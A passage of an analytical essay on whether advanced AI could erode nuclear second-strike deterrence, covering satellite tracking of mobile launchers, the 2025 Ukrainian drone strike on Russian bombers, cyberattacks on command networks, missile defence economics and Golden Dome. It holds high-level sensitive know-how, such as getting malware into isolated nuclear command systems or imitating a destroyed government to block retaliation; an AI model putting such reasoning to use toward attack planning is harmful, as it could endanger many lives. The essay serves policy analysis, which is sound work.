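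Small tracking failures soon add up. If a network had a 1 per cent chance each day of losing track of any given launcher, after ten days it would have lost about 12 of China's 130, unless it had found some of them again.

Buildings, hills and trees can hide a launcher even while a satellite is within range. Li calculated that on a street lined with three-storey buildings, a radar satellite would have less than a one in four chance of seeing a launcher. Hills rising at 45 degrees beside the road would block the view about as well, and tall roadside trees would block almost all of it. Adding satellites improves the chance of detection, because one is more likely to be high in the sky at any given moment.

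MacDonald (2023) argued in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that much of the debate underestimates mobile launchers by assuming that their crews will operate them badly. In his analysis, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep launchers safe today, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. Their safety therefore depends heavily on discipline. A crew that always shelters under the same bridge, or has to move in daylight because fuel is short, loses some of that protection.

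The main physical countermeasures are netting, decoys, tunnels and attacks on satellites. Ordinary netting hides a launcher from cameras, but hiding it from radar takes special materials. Decoys are more useful if the real launchers are also made to look like decoys, because both are then equally ambiguous. Pimpale, who thinks AI-assisted satellites could find most dispersed launchers, accepts that defenders could build decoys and tunnels fairly quickly. A tunnel hides movement completely, but an attacker could trap the launchers inside by destroying its fixed entrances. Shelters can multiply the number of targets. If each of 130 launchers moved secretly among ten shelters of its own, the attacker would have to destroy all 1,300 shelters to be sure of hitting every launcher.

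The victim could also jam the satellites or shoot them down. Destroying a few dozen large satellites would open wide gaps in coverage, but a constellation of thousands would survive many losses, and its owner could launch replacements in batches. Cheaper satellites would therefore make shooting them down less effective. Jamming would still work against many satellites at once, but the victim would have to jam empty areas too, or the jamming would show the attacker where to look.

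Press argues that sensors should be judged in combination. During the Cold War, American forces studied their targets in peacetime, concentrated different sensors at places the targets had to pass, and practised following them. Ground sensors at a road junction could detect a launcher that no satellite could. The limits of satellite radar therefore don't rule out tracking, but this doesn't show that combined sensors could follow every launcher in Russia or China at once. Press accepts that outsiders can't measure the current balance, and he thinks even the Russian and Chinese governments are probably unsure of it. The published evidence suggests that dispersed Russian and Chinese launchers would survive a search today, while North Korea's are much less secure.

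### Bombers and Ukraine's attack

An attacker can destroy parked bombers without nuclear weapons. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small quadcopter drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia inside wooden cabins on lorries. The cabins' roofs opened near the bases and the drones flew out. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Zelensky said the operation had used 117 drones and taken more than 18 months to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

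The attack showed that a much weaker state could get cheap weapons close to part of a nuclear power's deterrent without being noticed. Neither distance from the border nor air defences designed to stop aircraft and missiles had protected the bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its published doctrine allows for their use if an attack on critical military sites would undermine its ability to retaliate, but the losses were too small to do so. Bombers carry only about 13 per cent of the warheads in Russia's stockpile, and its silos, mobile launchers and submarines were untouched.

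The attack is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because human pilots steered the drones over mobile phone networks, although Ukraine's security service said software could take over if the signal failed. The target aircraft stood in the open, so shelters or even thick netting might have saved many of them. Destroying ten bombers was enough for Ukraine's purposes but would not be enough for a disarming strike.

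Secrecy would be much harder to keep in a larger operation. Ukraine needed only a handful of lorries. If an attacker needed 50 and each had a 95 per cent chance of escaping discovery, the chance that all 50 would escape is only about 8 per cent:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

If the victim found one of the attacker's lorries, it could search for the rest and disperse its forces. AI could plan routes and coordinate the attack, but it would not hide a lorry from a suspicious guard. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so it lost little surprise by attacking. An attacker that revealed itself in peacetime could face retaliation from all the forces it had missed.

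### Very small drones

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could destroy nuclear weapons and command posts unusually fast. Aschenbrenner's swarm of mouse-sized drones, the most ambitious version of this idea, would need far more range than today's smallest military drones have. The Black Hornet 3, a 33-gram scout drone, flies for about 25 minutes at up to 21 kilometres an hour, so it can travel less than 10 kilometres on one charge. The Russian mobile-launcher base at Teykovo, north-east of Moscow, is more than 700 kilometres from NATO territory.

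Recharging on the way is slow but possible in principle. In good summer light, a solar cell of 20 square centimetres might collect enough energy for about one flight a day. If the cell weighed nothing, the drone would reach Teykovo in about 11 weeks. Rain, wind and winter would lengthen the journey or end it. A ruby-throated hummingbird, weighing about 6 grams when it sets out, can fly some 800 kilometres across the Gulf of Mexico without stopping. It is therefore physically possible for a tiny machine to fly that far, though no engineer has built one.

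The drone would also need to carry something useful. A third of the Black Hornet's weight is about 11 grams, which might be enough to damage an aerial or a cable but would do nothing to the heavy steel and concrete door of a silo. More weight quickly costs range, because the power needed to hover rises with the weight to the power of 1.5 if the rotors stay the same size. Doubling the weight takes about 2.8 times the power:

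2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

Many drones could attack one launcher together, but they would all have to arrive in working order and strike at the same time as the drones at every other site.

A larger swarm is also harder to hide. If each of a million drones had a one-in-a-million chance of being found, the victim would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. The victim might mistake a single drone for an ordinary spying device, but would probably look for more.

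Small machines are better suited to watching than to sabotage. Biologists already follow birds with solar-powered satellite transmitters weighing about 5 grams, and a similar device on a launcher could report its position under cloud, trees or netting. That would close many of the gaps on which MacDonald's argument depends. The crew could look for the tracker, listen for its signals or park where the signals would be blocked. A tracker that transmitted only once an hour would be harder to detect, but the launcher could be anywhere within about 11,000 square kilometres by the next report.

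## Blocking retaliation: command networks and missile defence

An attacker that fails to destroy every weapon can still try to block the launch order or intercept the missiles in flight. AI is suited to breaking into a command network because that is largely a software problem. It helps less with interception, which also depends on rockets, orbits and factories.

### What a command network does

A state detects a missile attack mainly with satellites that sense the heat of the missiles' engines and radars that track the missiles later in flight. Officers pass the warning to national leaders, who may be in a bunker, an aircraft or a vehicle. The order to fire goes out by several routes, such as buried cables, satellites and different kinds of radio. American E-6B aircraft, for example, trail a wire several kilometres long to send very-low-frequency signals to submerged submarines. The aircraft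 can also launch silo missiles by radio if the underground crews cannot.

Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, estimates that even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets linked directly to its weapons. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Most other nuclear states have less money to spend on mobile command posts. A command network may therefore be easier to attack than the weapons it controls. Like Winter-Levy, Press thinks a delay alone could be enough.

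How much a delay in orders helps the attacker depends on the weapons involved. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, so a delay of another 15 could keep missiles in their silos until the warheads hit. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, too soon for that response even if the network worked perfectly. A mobile launcher that receives its order to disperse half an hour late may still be in its garrison, where one warhead can destroy it. A delay matters much less for a submarine already at sea, because it can stay hidden for weeks and fire later.

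### AI-aided cyberattack

A cyberattack could falsify warning data, slow the officers who interpret it, or keep an order from getting through. The attacker would first have to find flaws in the software, which AI is good at. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched widely used open-source programs. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The models available in 2026 are much stronger, and security researchers use them to find critical flaws in software that much of the web depends on.

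The owner of a network can use the same tools, and has the source code, which an attacker may have to steal. But the attacker can succeed by finding far fewer flaws. If a system has 20 serious flaws and the defender repairs the 19 that its AI finds, the remaining one may be enough for the attacker. Repairs to nuclear systems are also slow, because engineers have to check that each change has not introduced a new fault.

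The attacker must then reach the flaw. Nuclear states try to keep their most important command links off the internet, and some of their equipment is too old or simple to contain much software. Until 2019, the American network for sending nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks.

However, malware can reach isolated networks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, although the plant's control network had no internet connection. Its makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type. It worked gradually, so the damage looked like ordinary breakdowns. An attacker could not buy a copy of Russia's command network to practise on, or safely test its malware on the real one. In a disarming strike, the malware would also have to work everywhere within the same few minutes.

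Hidden access to a network can disappear when the owner replaces a computer or updates a program. Suppose an attacker has broken into five separate communication routes, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance of losing access to any one of them. After a year, the chance that it still has access to all five is

(0.95^12)^5 ≈ 0.05

The attacker could keep checking its access and break in again where necessary, but each attempt would risk discovery. AI could make those attempts quieter and faster. Separate communication routes give less protection if they run the same software, because one flaw might open all of them to attack. Secrecy helps the defender, because an attacker that blocks every route it knows about cannot be sure it has found them all.

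### Retaliation without a government

Britain has an arrangement that a cyberattack could hardly disrupt. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, and the navy locks them in safes on board. The commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. These "letters of last resort" reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his or her own judgement or put the submarine under an ally's command. The crew can fire without a code from shore.

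The Soviet Union's partly automated "dead hand", called Perimeter, entered service in 1985 to solve the same problem. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It would then monitor for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions and check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting the launch order by radio to surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

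Both arrangements reduce the benefit of killing a country's leaders, and let those leaders wait for better evidence of an attack, because retaliation no longer depends on their survival. Perimeter, however, carries some of the risks of automated launch. Both are vulnerable because they rely on a judgement that the government is gone. An attacker with very capable AI might try to imitate a working government after destroying the real one, so that the submarine commander left the letter sealed or Perimeter did not trigger a launch. The attacker would have to reproduce signals agreed in advance and deceive people who expect such tricks. The country's destruction would also be obvious to anyone who could receive foreign broadcasts.

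### Damage to command networks in a conventional war

An attacker might also disrupt nuclear command by accident. Press notes that almost every major American military operation since 1991 has begun with strikes on radars, communications and leaders. Against a nuclear power, these strikes could hit equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Intelligence officers could mistake a nuclear facility for a conventional one, and a strike on military leaders might kill people involved in nuclear decisions. If AI made such a campaign faster and more thorough, these accidents would be more likely.

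Damage to command networks matters most to states that plan to do more than retaliate. An order for simple retaliation can be very short. But Press expects Pakistan, North Korea and Russia to use nuclear threats or limited nuclear strikes to halt a conventional war they are losing. To do that, their leaders have to follow the battle, know which of their weapons remain, choose new targets, judge the results and still be able to negotiate. Even modest damage could make these leaders fear losing control, so they might disperse their weapons or delegate authority to fire them, although they could still retaliate. Press would be surprised if a major war in Korea stayed conventional.

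### The three phases of interception

A defender can try to intercept a long-range missile in any of three phases of its flight. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes, and their bright plume makes the missile easy to see. The missile has not yet released its warheads, but an interceptor has to be close enough to reach it in that time. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves time for several shots. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute, so an interceptor can protect only a small area, such as a city or a command post.

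The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined whether American defences could stop a single North Korean missile or a salvo of ten. It concluded that they probably could not do so reliably now or over the next 15 years. The study left out Russia and China because their larger and more advanced forces would be even harder to stop.

Decoys are the main problem for midcourse defence. Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can build balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, or hide the warhead itself inside a balloon. The atmosphere separates light decoys from warheads only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

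The United States has 44 interceptors for this phase, 40 in Alaska and four in California. They have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Only two of those tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none of the tests up to 2021 included complex decoys. Planners timed every successful test so that the sun would light up the target. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who co-chaired the study, had earlier found that the Pentagon exempted the system from its usual rule of testing before buying in order to meet a deadline set by President George W. Bush. The Pentagon fielded most of the interceptors before their design had succeeded in an intercept test.

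Success against shorter-range missiles is a poor guide to defence against intercontinental ones. Aschenbrenner's example, the defence against Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, looks less impressive when the ballistic missiles are counted separately. The American Physical Society counts about 170 slow drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own, and the defenders probably intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. The ballistic missiles flew at about 3 kilometres a second, less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead.

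### Multiple shots and decoys

Suppose 100 warheads survive a first strike. One Russian submarine can carry about that many on its 16 missiles, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success and the shots are independent, the results are as follows.

| Shots at each warhead | Warheads that get through, on average | Shots needed without decoys | Shots needed with ten decoys per warhead |
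|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 300 | 3,300 |

Even if the defender fires three shots at each of 100 warheads, it has only a 45 per cent chance of stopping them all (0.992^100 ≈ 0.45). If each warhead is accompanied by ten convincing decoys, the defender needs eleven times as many shots, because it has to fire at every object. Without decoys, checking the result of each shot before firing the next would reduce the number needed from 300 to about 124. But the American system has never been tested in this way, and it may be unable to distinguish a hit on a warhead from a hit on a piece of the rocket.

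As with submarines, interceptors may not fail independently, because a design fault or a good decoy could defeat all of them. If the chance of such a shared failure is 10 per cent, the average number of warheads that get through rises from 0.8 to about 11, and extra shots cannot bring it below 10.

AI could help most by telling warheads from decoys. If it correctly rejected 90 per cent of the 1,000 decoys in the example, the defender would have about 200 objects to shoot at instead of 1,100. But if it also mistook 2 per cent of the real warheads for decoys, two would get through without anyone firing at them. With a more cautious AI, the defender would fire at those two as well, but also at more decoys.

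How well AI could tell warheads from decoys depends on how much information the sensors collect. The interceptor detects the objects only about a minute before impact, and they remain points of light until the last few seconds. Better radars could watch them for much longer, and AI might notice that a balloon with a warhead inside cools or wobbles differently from an empty one. But the attacker could hide these differences by putting small heaters and weights in the empty balloons. It could also explode a nuclear weapon in space. A one-megaton explosion at a height of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, which would blind some of the tracking radars.

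### Interceptors in orbit

A defender could avoid most decoys by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning. For launches deep inside Russia or China, the interceptors would have to be in space. The United States first studied this in the early 1960s and returned to it under the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983. That programme produced a design called Brilliant Pebbles, in which small satellites would detect missiles and ram them. The first phase was to have 4,600 satellites, but the government cancelled the project in 1993.

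The difficulty is that satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that the missiles in China's new silos burn for about 190 seconds. If the defence needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and decide to fire, the interceptor has 160 seconds to arrive. At 4 kilometres a second it can travel 640 kilometres, so it can protect an area of

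π × 640² ≈ 1.3 million square kilometres

The Earth's surface is about 400 times larger than the area from which an interceptor can reach a missile, so roughly 400 interceptors must be in orbit for each one within reach. Keeping the satellites away from the poles would reduce this number, but the time an interceptor takes to accelerate would increase it.

A shorter burn makes interception much harder. If a missile burned for 100 seconds, an interceptor could travel only 280 kilometres in that time, and about 2,100 would have to be in orbit for each one within reach. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that shortening the burn this much would make a missile only 5 per cent heavier. He was replying to Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, supporters of Brilliant Pebbles, who had allowed 600 seconds to intercept the Soviet SS-18. Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's engines burn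 for only 245 to 264 seconds. Most of the extra time in Canavan and Teller's figure came after burnout, when the missile is already releasing its warheads.

AI could shorten the time it takes to identify a launch. Cutting it from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed by about a sixth against the 190-second missile and about a third against the 100-second one. But nobody would have time to review the decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

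The American Physical Society's estimates are higher than the result of this simple calculation because they are for a system that always has an interceptor in reach, and because they allow more time for detection. They apply to North Korean missiles and assume that the system does not protect Alaska or the northernmost American cities.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit, firing automatically | Interceptors in orbit, with 30 seconds to decide |
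|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

By these ratios, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could engage about 60 solid-fuel missiles launched together if they fired automatically, or 28 if someone had 30 seconds to decide. They could therefore try to stop all 16 missiles from one surviving Russian submarine. But if China launched the more than 100 missiles in its new silos together on warning, and the defence took 30 seconds to decide, the interceptors could engage fewer than half of them. The plan only makes sense after a first strike has destroyed nearly all of the other side's nuclear forces.

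Even with perfect coverage, the defender would get only one shot at each missile. A hit might not destroy the warhead, which could then fall short and explode in Canada or another country along its path.

The interceptors are vulnerable too. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles interceptors at about a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. An attacker could clear just the satellites above its missile fields and launch before others took their place, though it would have only about 200 seconds to do so. It could also use up interceptors by launching cheap rockets with plumes like those of real missiles.

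### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the idea in January 2025, when he ordered a missile shield against every kind of attack, including those by Russia and China. It became known as Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly meeting the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than 60 per cent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the budget office warned the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

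General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates misunderstand its design. The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the office had to assume the number and types of interceptors and could not know what the programme would cost.

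Guetlein's plan is also much less ambitious than Trump's order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against either a small attack by a state such as North Korea or a "decapitation" strike on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers. Protecting leaders and command posts is more realistic than protecting every city, because terminal defences work best over small areas. Protecting them would also strengthen America's ability to retaliate. But Russia or China could reasonably worry that the United States would use the same interceptors against the few missiles they had left after an American first strike.

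The space-based part remains uncertain. In April 2026 Guetlein told Congress that it might be left out because of its cost, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). In August he announced that 12 companies had passed the first round of ground tests. But by the end of November the Pentagon had removed five of them from parts of the competition for poor performance in that round, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing to build the hardware. Flight tests should begin in 2027.

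Money is also a problem. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Trump has asked for $18 billion more through a separate budget bill, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that he was unlikely to get it.

### Whether AI could make interception cheaper than attack

The American Physical Society estimates that North Korea could add a missile to a salvo for about $20 million, and that the United States would have to spend about 1,000 times as much on orbiting interceptors to match it. That estimate uses 2012 prices, and launching satellites has since become much cheaper. A more generous calculation can test how far AI might change the ratio.

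Stein and colleagues' lowest price for an interceptor is $1.3 million, which they consider unrealistically low. Each satellite might weigh 600 kilograms, and SpaceX's own launch costs may be as low as $857 a kilogram, which adds about $500,000. At $1.8 million each, the 3,600 interceptors needed to stop one more solid-fuel missile would cost about $6.5 billion. The table shows how the ratio changes if AI cuts that cost tenfold, as Pimpale expects, and then if a first strike also destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles. After such a strike, the rival must have built 20 more missiles for one more to survive.

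| | Defender's cost | Rival's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's lowest prices | $6.5 billion | $20 million | 330 |
| Interceptors ten times cheaper | $650 million | $20 million | 33 |
| The same, after a first strike that destroys 95 per cent | $650 million | $400 million | 1.6 |

A very successful first strike almost reverses the ratio, while cheaper interceptors alone do not come close. After such a strike, a rich attacker could afford missile defence. At $180,000 each, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would cost about $18 billion, less than a tenth of the Pentagon's estimate for Golden Dome.

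The result depends heavily on its assumptions, most of which favour the defender. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, while a missile can serve for 30. Buying six sets of interceptors to cover those 30 years would raise the final ratio from 1.6 to about 10. If the rival put its new missiles where half of them would survive, the ratio would be 16 before counting replacements. The assumed price of the interceptor may also be far too low. The budget office's figures imply at least $23 million for each one over its life, assuming that the government buys four sets of 7,800 in 20 years. Even if that price fell tenfold, the final ratio would be about 20.

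Faster interceptors would not solve the problem, because the extra fuel makes them too heavy. The physicist David Wright calculated in 2026 that an interceptor with a speed of 9.9 kilometres a second would weigh nearly 20 tons. AI might design a lighter engine or a smaller guidance package, but the interceptor would still need fuel to reach that speed.

Lasers could change the calculation more, because they can fire repeatedly without using up an interceptor. To disable a solid-fuel missile from 300 kilometres, a laser would need about 3 megawatts of power and would have to stay focused on the missile for 5 to 20 seconds. The US Navy's best-known shipboard laser has 60 kilowatts, a fiftieth as much. The American Physical Society expects no laser to be capable of this within 15 years, and *War on the Rocks* expects it to take decades, if it is possible at all. Both forecasts assume human engineers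 working at the usual speed. Lasers are one of the clearer cases where much faster research could matter, because no known physical law rules out a more powerful one.

### Weapons that avoid missile defence

A state that doubts its ballistic missiles would get through can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and destroy a coastal city, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly low and take a long route around radars. Interceptors designed for ballistic missiles would not work against either. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had successfully tested both weapons.

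Poseidon would take two and a half days to travel 6,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, but retaliation does not have to be fast. A fast torpedo is also noisy, so a defender with a good network of underwater sensors might hear and attack it. Travelling quietly would take longer. Fighter aircraft could also shoot down Burevestnik if the defender found it in time.

Other Russian and Chinese weapons avoid only some defences. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides on an ordinary rocket, then separates and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, below the reach of midcourse interceptors. An interceptor in orbit could still attack the rocket while its engines were burning. Russia's new Sarmat missile may be able to approach the United States over the South Pole, away from most American radars, but it would be just as vulnerable during launch.

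These weapons still have to survive the first strike. Russia can launch Poseidon from only a few specially built submarines, which an attacker could sink in port, and the crews would still need an order or authority to fire. Unusual delivery systems therefore help most against an attacker that relies on missile defence to stop a large number of surviving weapons, and less against one that could find almost every weapon before launch.

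## Whether threatened states could adapt in time

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said much of the argument depends on whether progress in AI turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states face a window of vulnerability, a period in which their deterrents are exposed because the threat has arrived before the countermeasure.

### A simple timeline

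Suppose a threat takes T years to field, the victim notices it after N years, and the countermeasure takes C years from then. The window lasts

W = C − (T − N)

where T − N is the warning time. If the threat takes three years, the victim notices after one and the countermeasure takes five, the window is three years. If the victim notices only when the threat is complete, the window is five years. A negative result means that the countermeasure is ready first.

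The table extends this example to show what AI might change. It assumes that the attacker spends one year on secret research and two on construction that the victim can see. It also assumes that the victim needs three years to design its countermeasure and two to build it.

| | Warning (years) | Countermeasure (years) | Window (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim notices when construction starts | 2 | 5 | 3 |
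| Victim notices only on completion | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacker's research is ten times faster | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Attacker's research and construction are both ten times faster | 0.2 | 5 | 4.8 |
| The same, but the victim also designs ten times faster | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| The same attacker, but the victim uses decoys that take six months | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Faster construction lengthens the window of vulnerability, because it removes most of the victim's warning. Faster research alone does not, because the victim still sees two years of construction, but it could bring new threats more often. If a new threat appeared every ten years and each left a three-year window, the victim would be exposed 30 per cent of the time. If one appeared every three years, the victim would always be exposed.

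A disarming strike on a state with several kinds of nuclear force would work only if all of them were vulnerable at the same time. If submarines, mobile launchers and silos were each vulnerable a third of the time, independently of one another, all three would be vulnerable together only about 4 per cent of the time. But a large lead in AI could make these periods overlap, since the same research effort might threaten all three at once.

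### Threats that are hard to notice

A threatened state can watch an attacker's satellites go into orbit, and can often learn about a large interceptor programme from budgets, contracts and factories. Winter-Levy worries about software that finds launchers in images the attacker already has. Such software leaves far fewer traces, because it might run on existing computers in an existing building.

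A threatened state might not discover a method of defeating its second strike until after the method started working. If it discovered the method two years later and needed five more years to respond, it would be vulnerable for seven years.

A threatened state can build decoys and change how its launchers move before anyone has found a way to track them. But this means paying for protection against threats that may never appear, which governments have usually been reluctant to do. A state also has less reason to strike first if it thinks it has time to respond, and that is harder to believe when the next breakthrough could happen in secret inside a data centre.

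### A century of science in ten years

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper informed by interviews with national security leaders, ask what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Over the following decade, the field would make a century of progress at the old rate. By 2040 it would reach the point that planners would otherwise have expected in

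2030 + 10 × 10 = 2130

The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines and keep them in service until late this century. In this scenario, before the last submarine had gone on patrol, sensing technology would be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected the submarines to face at the end of their lives.

The example is not a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues say the effect of AI on science is still too uncertain to quantify. They suggest AI might, for example, help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

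A century of research would not necessarily make the oceans transparent, either. Magnetic signals fade so steeply with distance that a detector a thousand times as sensitive would reach only ten times as far. The attacker would also have to build and deploy the detectors, which would give the defender some warning. The example is more convincing about the defender's problem, because a navy can update a submarine's software and tactics but cannot easily redesign a hull it has already built.

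Pruet had made the general argument three months earlier with two colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). They describe defence planning as a match between two clocks, the pace at which a country develops its weapons and the pace of the science that its adversaries can use against those weapons. They expect AI to speed up the second much more than the first.

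Their evidence includes protein structure prediction. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match what the AI system AlphaFold achieved in 2020. An analyst in 2015 would have had little basis for predicting that it would happen so soon.

They also argue that AI makes it affordable to try ideas that are unlikely to work. Employing six mathematicians at $20,000 a month each costs $1.44 million a year, and in that time they might produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, about five million times less than the mathematicians' idea, so it could be a better use of money even if it were far less likely to succeed.

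This works when an answer is easy to check. Generous and colleagues include detecting undersea vehicles among their examples, but it fits less well than code-breaking. A computer can test a code-breaking algorithm immediately, while someone has to take a submarine detector to sea and try it on submarines that are trying to hide.

If they are right about the timelines, repairing today's deterrent may take too long. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including weapons the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

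### How fast AI is improving

AI progress has sped up. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and reported their findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it.

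Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A rival government would probably learn even less about a secret military project. In the same article, METR's Ajeya Cotra says she expects that AI systems produced by a full cycle of self-improvement could develop new weapons very quickly.

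METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for another year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

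But equal multiples do not always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report below 4 per cent. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below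 50 per cent.

This disagreement about timing matters less for a navy than it might seem. Pruet and colleagues note that much of it is now over whether the timescale is two years or ten, and that security institutions take much longer than either to change.

Mathematics gives the clearest example of a sudden advance. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Within days, Claude helped cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code to 76,000, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. A problem can stay unsolved for generations and then be solved with little warning. But no computer can check that a plan will find every Russian submarine the way it can check every line of a proof.

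AI is weaker at tasks where success is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real research is harder than most benchmarks too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. That is rapid improvement, but far from completing half of all 27-hour tasks. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some kinds of software. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is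 growing.

A disarming strike would need both work that is easy to score, such as identifying launchers in labelled images, and work that requires judgement, such as deciding whether an enemy has hidden a new kind of decoy.

### Factories, tests and armed forces

A large speedup in one part of a process can speed up the whole by much less. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's overall rate of progress only doubled. Part of the difference may be that the model is new. But faster programmers still have to wait for experiments to run, and a weapons programme involves much more waiting.

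Generous and colleagues say that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If half of that time went on design and analysis, and AI made that half ten times faster, the job would still take

5 / 10 + 5 = 5.5 years

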